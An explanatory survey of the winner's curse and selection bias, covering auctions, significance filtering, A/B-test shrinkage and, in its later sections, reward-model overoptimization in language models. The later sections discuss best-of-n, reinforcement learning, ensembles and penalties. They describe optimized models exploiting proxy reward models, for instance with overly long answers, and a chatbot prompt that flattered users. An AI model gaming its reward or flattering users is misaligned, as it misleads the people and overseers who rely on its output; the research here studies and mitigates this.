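Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested the common objection that professionals would not make these mistakes. They had managers from construction firms bid in auctions where the lowest offer won, as when builders compete for a contract. The winner of such an auction tends to have underestimated the cost. The managers did no better or worse than the students. Since firms that kept losing money on contracts would go bankrupt, the researchers concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade that did not carry over to an unfamiliar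 setting. The result is weak evidence of how the managers bid for real contracts, where they may know which jobs are risky and what their competitors usually charge.

### What experience teaches

Laboratory bidders with a lot of practice largely overcome the curse. They rarely bid more than the prize is worth on average when their estimate is the highest, and they make a profit, though much less than in equilibrium. Some of this improvement may come from selection, if people who had lost money were less likely to return for later sessions.

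Learning about rivals' estimates helps beginners too. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, so everyone can see when the others drop out. Inexperienced bidders lost money in Kagel and Levin's English auctions, but less than in sealed-bid ones. With six bidders and an ε of $12, they lost an average of $1.55 an auction. When the experimenters also announced the lowest estimate, they made an average of $1.56. In these auctions, the best estimate of the value is the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates, so a bidder who knows the lowest can average it with her own. Bidders seemed to average their own estimate with those of everyone who had dropped out, which gave nearly the same prices without requiring them to consider what winning implies.

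Oil companies get much slower feedback than people in a laboratory. A company may need years to learn what a tract is worth, and by then the people who valued it may have moved to other jobs. They may also resist attempts to correct for overestimates by lowering bids. Kagel and Levin repeat a story from a geologist at a large oil company. The bidding department began to reduce its bids relative to the geologists' estimates, so the company won very few tracts. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates.

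## Selection bias in large collections of experiments

A company that runs a website can estimate the effect of a change within days by running an A/B test. It shows the new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others, then compares how the two groups behave. Large companies run thousands of these tests at once.

Companies mostly launch the changes that did well in experiments, so the estimates for launched changes are too high on average. A company can measure the excess by testing launched changes again on new users. The second estimate played no part in the decision to launch, so on average it equals the true effect, and the average drop from the first estimate to the second is the size of the optimizer's curse. One pair of tests is not enough to measure this because both estimates are noisy, but hundreds of pairs give a good average. The method works only if the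 company retests every launched change or a random sample, and counts all the results. If it leaves out disappointing results, the second estimates will be too high as well.

### Significance as a filter

Researchers make a similar selection when they report only statistically significant results. An estimate usually counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate's noise. A study's power is its chance of reaching significance. Simulations had suggested that significant results exaggerate effects most when power is low, and van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved this for normal errors in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*.

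The exaggeration depends only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error. The table applies their formulas to four cases. The last column concerns 95% confidence intervals, which contain the true effect in 95% of all studies but not necessarily in 95% of the significant ones.

| True effect (in standard errors) | Power | Average exaggeration in significant results | Share of significant results whose 95% interval contains the true effect |
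|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times | 60% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 84% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times | 95% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | 97% |

When the true effect is one standard error, a perfectly accurate estimate would not be significant. An estimate can reach significance only if it has a large error.

Researchers often use the estimate from a small pilot study to decide how large the next study should be. Suppose the pilot had 52% power and exaggerated the effect by the average factor of 1.4. If the next study is planned to have 80% power for the estimated effect, it will have only about 52% power for the true effect, and may well fail to confirm it.

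Shrinkage removes most of the exaggeration. Suppose true effects and errors are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The significant estimates average 2.6 in size, while the corresponding true effects average 1.33. Halving the estimates gives an average of 1.30. Van Zwet and Cator proved that the remaining gap vanishes as the threshold rises, while the bias in the raw estimates grows.

They also looked for the filter in published research. Among more than a million results from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019, strikingly few lay within two standard errors of zero. For comparison, they collected 732 results from preliminary analyses in 51 papers, where they expected less selection, and found that small results were the most common. They infer that small true effects are the most common too. This doesn't strictly follow, because the same pattern would appear if every true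 effect equalled one standard error, but significant results would also be unreliable in that case, as the table shows.

### Genetic findings in new samples

Genetic studies apply a much stricter filter, testing hundreds of thousands of markers and keeping the few with the strongest links to a disease. *The projack*, an article on correcting the resulting bias, describes a study that tested 480,000 markers in 1,350 people with psoriasis and 1,400 without it. The researchers then measured ten of the most significant markers again in 5,000 patients and 5,000 other people. All ten links were weaker the second time. The chance of this would have been about one in a thousand if the markers were independent and each link had been equally likely to look stronger or weaker. The marker with the strongest link weakened comparatively little, as the table would predict if its true effect was many standard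 errors from zero.

*Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* checks corrected estimates across many genetic studies of measurable traits. The researchers lowered the original estimates to account for selection, then used them to predict how often findings should replicate in new samples. Findings replicated at the predicted rate in papers that reported their sample sizes accurately and used populations of similar ancestry for the original and replication samples. Only 12% of the published papers met these conditions, so the result provides little information about the rest. The researchers attribute this to problems with study design and reporting, which correcting for selection would not fix.

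Geneticists can find more true links between markers and traits by merging the original and new samples than by analyzing them separately. But the merged estimate still contains the lucky errors that made a marker stand out in the original sample.

### Meta's correction for A/B tests

Most companies cannot afford to repeat every test, so they have looked for ways to correct the first estimate. The simplest is to estimate the prior variance of true effects from past tests, as a hierarchical model does, and shrink all new estimates toward zero with that variance. The March 2026 version of *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by researchers at Meta, gives each test its own prior variance instead:

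prior variance for this test = (estimate² + prior variance learned from past tests) / 4

A large estimate therefore widens its own prior, which reduces the shrinkage. The table compares the two methods when the variance learned from past tests and the noise variance are both 1.

| Estimate | Corrected with the same prior for every test | Corrected with Meta's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
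| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 5.41 |

Meta's method lowers estimates by less than one standard error, and the correction shrinks toward zero as the estimate grows. This makes sense if a few changes have much larger effects than the rest, because a huge estimate then probably comes from one of them. It would be a mistake if huge estimates usually came from faults, such as a program that counts some purchases twice. With the Student-t errors in the earlier example, an estimate of 6 should shrink to only 0.77.

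One simulation kept only the statistically significant tests. When true effects followed the assumed prior, using that prior for every test worked best and left no bias. The raw estimates were too high, and their 90% intervals contained the true effect less often as the tests became noisier. Meta's method also lost accuracy, but much more slowly.

They then tested priors that were wrong in several ways. When true effects were larger on average than the prior assumed, or had heavier tails, the single prior shrank the estimates for the best changes too much. With very heavy tails, it did worse than the raw estimates, while Meta's method still did better than them.

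In another simulation, changes had to do well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only revenue. A good result on clicks was evidence that a change was good. The single prior did not include this evidence, so it shrank the estimates too much. Meta's method had less bias when the two measures were closely related, but its intervals were wider than necessary and its mean squared error was higher than the single prior's.

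Meta also repeated 167 real tests on later users. The table shows how far, on average, each kind of estimate was from the second result. The share of 90% intervals that proved right comes from an earlier, shorter version of *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*.

| Estimate | Average distance from the second result (in thousandths) | 90% intervals that proved right |
|---|---|---|
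| Raw | 1.280 | 92% |
| Same prior for every test | 1.121 | 91% |
| Meta's method | 1.012 | 91% |

Meta's method reduced the average distance from the second results by 21%. The true improvement is probably larger, because the second results are noisy too. If both tests were equally noisy and the raw estimates had no bias, even a perfect forecast would have missed the second results by about 0.9 thousandths on average. The intervals show no advantage for either correction. With 167 tests, a difference of one percentage point is well within chance, so selection doesn't seem to have damaged the raw intervals much in this set.

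### Three aims of a correction

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three reasons a company may want a correction: forecasting how the treatment it launches will perform, estimating the value of the best treatment, and minimizing regret, the loss from launching the wrong treatment.

In the example that accompanied the proof, option B won with an estimate of 11, although it was worth 8 and option A was worth 10. The estimate exceeded B's worth by 3 and A's by 1, and the difference of 2 is the regret from choosing B. A single corrected number therefore can't be right on average for both the launched treatment and the best one unless the two are always the same.

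A government that plans to send the best of several reminder messages needs a forecast for the message it picks. Berman and colleagues think a company that keeps experimenting may care more about the value of the best treatment. Regret depends only on which treatment the company launches, so a correction that lowers the forecast without changing the choice doesn't change regret.

They compared methods in simulations with two treatments and 20 to 100 people, repeating each setting 20,000 times. Cross-fitting chooses a treatment with half the data and estimates its effect with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The bootstrap subtracts a simulated overshoot, as in the school-district example, but draws its new samples from the real data instead of a fitted model. The table lists the method they recommend for each aim.

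| Gap between the treatments (in standard deviations of people's outcomes) | Least bias for the launched treatment | Least bias for the best treatment | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | All the same |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw estimates |
| 0.8 | Raw estimates | Raw estimates | Raw estimates |

Choosing by the raw estimates gives the least regret because it uses all the data. Suppose two treatments have 50 people each and their true effects differ by 0.2. A company that chooses the treatment with the higher raw estimate picks the worse one 16% of the time. If it chooses with only half the data, that rises to 24%, and its average regret rises by half.

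Cross-fitting doesn't exactly estimate the value of the treatment that the company launches, either. The two halves of the data may lead to different choices, and then the estimate is an average over both treatments. Choosing with all the data also gives a better treatment on average than choosing with half, so cross-fitting tends to underestimate the launched treatment's value slightly unless the treatments are equally good.

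Berman and colleagues also simulated tests resembling those on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, where they estimated that 82% of variations have no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few treatments, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew towards ten. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few treatments. Raw estimates had the least regret however many treatments there were.

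That last result is no evidence against choosing by posterior mean. The simulated treatments all had the same number of users, so their estimates were about equally noisy and shrinkage had almost no chance to change their order. There was also little data for estimating the prior. When a test has only two treatments with equal standard errors, the version of shrinkage used in the simulations treats them as identical unless their estimates differ by more than 1.4 standard errors. A company with thousands of past tests would have a much better prior.

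### When the correction changes what a company launches

Meta's method also keeps the order of equally noisy estimates, even though each has its own prior variance. Tests on a real platform differ in size, so a precise estimate of a small gain can rank above a noisy estimate of a larger one after shrinkage, as the well-studied project ranked above the speculative one.

Correcting for selection bias can also change whether the company launches anything. Berman and colleagues describe a company that has already improved its current version many times. Most new versions will be no better, so the company needs to know whether the winner's gain covers the cost of switching. Reducing the bias helps, but some corrections add so much variance that the company can no longer tell whether the winner is better.

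The problem also affects how companies choose their launch rules. A natural way to compare two rules is to add up the estimated gains each would have produced in past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that the same selection biases this total, which can then favour rules that do badly in future. Adding more past tests doesn't remove the bias.

Most changes to a good website make it worse, so suppose the true effects of proposed changes have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and each test has a noise variance of 1. A company could launch every change with an estimate above 0, or only those with an estimate above 1.

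| Launch rule | Estimated total gain per 1,000 tests | True total gain per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 0 | 200 | −20 |
| Estimate above 1 | 129 | 25 |

The first rule looks better on the raw totals, but it harms the website. It would still look better with a million tests, because the noise in each test stays the same. Shrinkage gives the right answer because an estimate has to exceed 1 before its posterior mean is above 0.

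### Eight rounds of improving a chatbot

Small gains from repeated tests can add up to a large false total. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that rewrites the prompt for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight rounds, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new prompts. Clinicians reviewed the proposals, and the company then tested up to three of them against the current prompt for about 48 hours. It kept the new prompt with the largest measured gain in the share of users who came back the next day, if that prompt had passed automated safety checks.

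Seven rounds produced a winner, and the winners' measured gains compound to 29.4%. But the company had picked most of the winners because their measured gains were the largest, and only two of the gains were significant on their own. Zhu and colleagues therefore fitted a prior to all 19 prompts the company had tested. The prior had a mean gain of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the standard error of a prompt's measured gain averaged 3.05%. They shrank each winner's gain toward 1.02%.

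| Round | Measured gain | Adjusted gain | Standard error of the measured gain | Weight on the measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 1.63% | 5.00% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.45% | 1.48% | 2.74% | 0.32 |
| 3 | No new prompt | 0% | – | – |
| 4 | 1.52% | 1.10% | 4.46% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.56% | 2.43% | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1.77% | 1.30% | 2.42% | 0.38 |
| 7 | 3.09% | 1.91% | 2.16% | 0.43 |
| 8 | 6.53% | 2.53% | 3.07% | 0.27 |

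The adjusted gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. As a check, Zhu and colleagues simulated the selection in each round and subtracted the average overestimate, which gave 11.1%. Both figures depend on the same fitted prior, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the prior is right.

The interval treats the prior as known, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, but with only 19 prompts, the standard error of the prior's mean is about 0.8 percentage points. If that mean were 0 instead of 1.02% and everything else stayed the same, the total would be about 7.7%. So over 40% of the adjusted gain depends on the belief that a typical new prompt helps.

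The same belief could have changed what the company launched in round 3, when it kept the old prompt because no candidate had a measured gain. With the fitted prior, even a candidate measured as precisely as the winner of round 7 would have a positive adjusted gain if its measured result was above −1.3%. The company may therefore have rejected a prompt that its own prior would have favoured.

Over the same period, the share of all users who came back the next day rose by 13.7%. Zhu and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways too. No group stayed on the original prompt throughout, since the company does not keep users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse.

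Shrinkage also can't correct for the difference between getting users to return and improving their mental health. In round 4, one candidate had an acceptable return rate but flattered users or agreed with them too readily in 13.8% of its messages, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt. The automated checks excluded it.

### What each remedy costs

To compare the remedies, suppose a company tests ten changes whose true effects have mean 0 and variance 1, and each full-sized test has a noise variance of 1. The company launches the change that looks best and wants to forecast its effect. The typical error below is the square root of the average squared error.

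| Method | Average true effect of the launched change | Average overestimate | Typical error of the forecast | Extra users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.36 | None |
| Shrinkage with the correct prior | 1.09 | 0 | 0.71 | None |
| Choosing with half the users and forecasting with the rest | 0.89 | 0 | 1.41 | None |
| Raw choice, then a new test of the winner | 1.09 | 0 | 1.00 | One more full-sized test |

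Shrinkage requires the fewest resources and is the most accurate remedy if the prior is right. If the company assumes the true effects have a variance of 1 when the variance is really 0.25, it will still overestimate the winner's effect by 0.52 on average. The other two remedies would remain unbiased because they don't need a prior.

Splitting the users costs nothing extra, but the company makes a worse choice, and its forecast is about as inaccurate as the raw estimate. Half of the users who saw the nine losing changes are used for neither the choice nor the forecast. Meta's researchers object that splitting requires larger tests, so a company can run fewer of them. Splitting also fails when both halves share the same error, as with the straight-line model of the drug dose.

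A new test keeps the better choice and gives an independent forecast, but it needs more users and time. Retesting every winner for 48 hours would have roughly doubled the testing time for Ash. Users may also respond differently by the second test, for example because a feature is no longer new, so a drop between the tests isn't always due to selection. Meta's researchers consider large-scale replication too expensive.

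A company can combine the two approaches by retesting a small random sample of its launches and using the results to check the prior it applies to the rest. Meta's 167 repeated tests provided a similar check and showed that a single prior shrank the estimates for the best changes too much.

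## Experiments with learned reward models

A program that writes 1,000 answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest is subject to the optimizer's curse. The reward model learned to score answers from a limited number of human judgements, so some answers get scores that are too high, and picking the highest score favours those answers. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the winner's curse as a risk for any method that trains a model of the objective and then optimizes against it.

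A reward model gives a particular answer the same score every time, so its errors do not look like noise. But part of the error would change if we collected new judgements and retrained the model, and would average zero over many retrainings. Choosing the highest score favours answers for which this part is positive, and the resulting shortfall is the optimizer's curse in the strict sense. Another part would recur in every retraining, for instance if the judges always overrated long answers. Selection does not cause this error, though a wide search will find more answers that have it. Rescoring the chosen answer with a second reward model, trained the same way on new judgements, would on average remove the inflation caused by selection, but the score would still be too high if the judges overrate long answers and the chosen answer is long.

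### History: overestimates in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the first kind of error in Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. The algorithm uses the same estimates to pick the next action and to value it. According to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), Thrun and Schwartz explained its overestimates in 1993.

The excess accumulates because each estimate is used to compute earlier ones. Suppose every situation offers two equally good actions, each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the program counts future reward at 90% of its value. Picking the higher estimate adds 0.56 at each step, on top of 90% of the excess from the next step. In a long chain of decisions, the total excess B satisfies B = 0.56 + 0.9B, so it approaches 5.6, ten times the excess from a single choice.

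Van Hasselt's 2010 remedy, Double Q-learning, adapted a statistical method that Stone described in 1974. It values the chosen action with a second set of estimates, which replaces the overestimate with an underestimate. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) notes that either bias can be large, depending on the problem, and that neither Q-learning nor Double Q-learning lets a programmer control its size. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) points out that averaging several sets of estimates reduces the overestimate but never eliminates it. Its method instead uses the lowest of several estimates for each action, so a programmer can move the bias from positive to negative by adding more estimates.

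Later programs used neural networks to store the estimates. They usually keep a current network and an older copy of it. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and the copy to estimate that action's value. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that using two estimates removes the upward bias whatever the source of the errors. That would require the two networks' errors to be independent, but a network shares many of its errors with its recent copy. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

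### History: a reward model in place of people

Measuring how far reward models mislead a search is expensive if people have to judge every answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true values. They used this model to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels.

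They then optimized against the proxies using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the latter of which changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, which they call overoptimization.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores, set so that the original model averages zero, followed these curves:

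best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, with a gold score of 1.25. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so their gold scores fell less. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the curve in their setting, though they caution that it may not hold elsewhere.

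More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so equal divergences do not mean equal amounts of optimization across methods.

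### What the rise and fall imply

Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of noise alone. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normal, then the expected gold score is the same weighted average as the posterior mean of an exam mark. The highest of n normal scores and d both grow roughly in proportion to √(log n). The gold score should therefore rise in an almost straight line as d increases, but less steeply than the proxy score.

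They interpret the gap between the initial slopes of the two scores as regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the bend, which β controls, to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In another experiment in the same setting, optimized models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. If longer answers tended to be better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

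Noise with heavy enough tails could also produce the bend, as the Student-t example showed, and Gao and colleagues leave that possibility open. Their experiment omits the difference between a reward model and real human intentions, since the gold model is only a stand-in for people.

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning described this win rate well, with half the prediction error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimization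 and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature the models exploited.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, a KL limit of K, and a share p of all possible answers that suit a given question, the average gain in gold score is at most

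σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the question. The data contain no information about which answers outside the comparisons are good, so the largest possible gain is about the gain from choosing the best of 2pM normal draws. The limit K on divergence caps the gain in a similar way, but raising K above log(1 + 2pM) cannot increase the maximum gain.

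They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They applied best-of-n to 128 new questions with up to 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score at any n was close to linear in √(log M), with an R² (the share of variation the line explains) of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than the alternatives. Either way, the gains from more data diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

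Their proof also considers an ideal Bayesian reward model, which scores each answer by its expected gold score given all the comparisons. Under their assumptions, the average gold score of the chosen answer equals its average proxy score however hard the system optimizes, by the same argument as the zero-surprise proof. With more optimization, the gold score would rise to the limit the data allow and stay there. If more optimization against a proxy lowers the gold score, the proxy therefore cannot be a correct posterior mean of this kind.

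### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

If reward models had heavy-tailed errors, the theorems on rare large errors could explain the fall even if the kind of answer did not change. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by a chat model.

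The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts were approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text had a heavy tail. One outlier might indicate that they did, but another test was consistent with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on the chat model's texts, because a language model is more like a chat model than a random text generator.

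Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the experiments also included an automated search for high-scoring text. It found text that scored about 1.9 points above average but that the chat model would almost never write. A model that produced this text one time in a hundred would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13. The search did not find the exploits described in the KL theorem, which give large gains in score at a small KL divergence.

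These measurements are of scores, not errors. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, but they do not show that the errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. Sixteen thousand samples also provide little information about answers that occur once in 100,000. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the tail for each question from the highest scores among the candidate answers, and uses it to decide how cautiously to choose. Including too few high scores makes the estimate noisy, while including too many brings in ordinary answers.

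Even normal scores can produce a rise and fall if wrong answers vary more than right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the highest score among right answers with the highest among wrong ones. If right answers have the higher mean score but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

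n = exp(½ × (difference in means / difference in standard deviations)²)

Suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong answers on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest wrong score matches the highest right score at about 7 candidates. With a standard deviation of 1.25, this happens at about 3,000. Yano and colleagues suggest estimating this number of candidates without checking any answers, by splitting the scores into two normal groups and assuming the group with the higher mean contains the right answers. That assumption fails if the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

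Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated how the shape of the errors affects best-of-n selection with up to 512 candidates. True values lay between fixed limits, and the correlation between proxy and true value took six levels. Performance never declined with normal or Laplace errors, but it declined at all six correlations with Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. When normal errors were largest for the worst options, it declined in four of six cases, in one by 1.9 standard deviations of the true values. In one case with a decline, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so ranking most pairs correctly does not guarantee that the top scores are reliable.

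Declines were less common with real reward models. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions, and four reward models scored them. None showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. With one reward model given only the answer, accuracy on the harder set peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Adding a placeholder for the missing question largely removed this decline. In public data on 65 other combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. Other reward models could behave differently, and tests with 32 answers cannot rule out a decline at 1,000.

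### Choosing how many candidates to compare

Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores. If u is an answer's proxy rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the chance that the winner has rank u is proportional to u^(n − 1). With 64 candidates, almost half of winners come from the top 1% of answers by proxy score.

Suppose the true reward equals u for the lowest 95% of answers, then falls in a straight line to zero at the very top.

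| Candidates | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.28 |

The proxy is perfect for 95% of answers, yet with 64 candidates the winner is worse on average than an answer picked at random.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, as n increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The theorem is stated for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. For example, if an answer is right only when its proxy rank lies between 0.5 and 0.9 or in the top 0.1%, best-of-n is right 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so its accuracy has two turning points.

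Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds: as n varies, the average true reward from best-of-n can have no more turning points than the curve linking proxy rank to average true reward. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion is therefore right when the true reward rises with rank and then falls, as in the table. In that case, any peak is at the best n.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for that peak. It converts proxy scores to ranks and solves for the n at which one more candidate would neither help nor hurt:

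average of [true reward × (1 + n log u)], over the winners' ranks u = 0

Computing the average requires true rewards for a sample of answers, as Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest collecting these once, from a stronger but more expensive reward model or judge. The sample has to include enough top-ranked answers, because 100 answers are unlikely to reveal a fault that affects only the top 0.1%.

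HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With scores of 3, 2 and 1 and a λ of 1, it picks the three candidates 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A λ of 0 means choosing at random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, a candidate's rank no longer predicts its true reward among the answers the method chooses. Like the quantilizer, soft best-of-n spreads its choices over several good candidates, but setting λ this way requires true rewards.

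In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once there were roughly 50 candidates. Because they built in the error themselves, the experiment shows that the method can correct a known kind of error, but not how common that error is.

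A second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from a separate gold model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak and avoided the decline. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best λ was 0, meaning the proxy was useless. Their summary of these runs does not give an average gain across proxies.

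### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach lowers the scores that a reward model has little basis for. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use its error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the score before choosing an answer. Training the network requires questions and generated answers but no human judgements.

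The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics, harder mathematics and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The small network was trained only on the school mathematics. Each cell below gives the best accuracy across all numbers of candidates tested, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
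| School mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed most of the fall in accuracy. On the other two tasks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model gave more correct answers than combining the penalty with the reward model. On mixed reasoning, the reward model's choices among 512 answers were almost always wrong. Noise unrelated to quality cannot explain this, because it would leave the choices no worse than random. The best accuracies are also slightly too high, because they are the highest of several noisy results on the same questions.

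Accuracy also depended on what the small network predicted. In a separate comparison on school mathematics with 512 candidates, accuracy was 81.0% when the network predicted the reward model's response, 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network, and 71.2% with no penalty.

Pessimism of this kind differs from shrinkage because a penalty lowers even the low estimates that shrinkage would raise. Of the two projects estimated at −1 and −0.5, shrinkage favoured the first, but a penalty of one standard deviation would lower them to −3 and −1.2 and favour the second. A pessimist may therefore reject the option with the higher expected value. This is reasonable if unfamiliar answers are usually worse than the prior suggests, as they seem to be when a search selects for high scores.

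### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble of reward models is the nearest practical equivalent to estimating the same answer's value several times. Suppose true values have a variance of 1 and each reward model's error also has a variance of 1, half of which is shared by all the models. A system picks whichever of ten answers has the highest average score.

| Reward models in the ensemble | Average true value of the chosen answer | Average overestimate |
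|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Most of the benefit of an ensemble comes from the first few models. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), earlier work found no gain from a fourth or fifth member. The paper reduces computation by giving one network three separate output layers. When a larger gold model scored the results of reinforcement learning, this network did about as well as three separate reward models, and both avoided much of the decline in gold score that a single reward model caused.

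*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models. In best-of-n sampling with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Two more cautious rules avoided it: taking the lowest score from any member, much like Maxmin Q-learning, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

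Disagreement between the models in an ensemble measures only the errors they don't share. In the example, an engineer who saw three models agree closely might take their disagreement as the whole error and keep 86% of the average score. The correct weight is 60%, so her forecast for the chosen answer would be too high by 0.5. With an unlimited number of models, she would be nearly certain of the average score even though it still contained the shared error.

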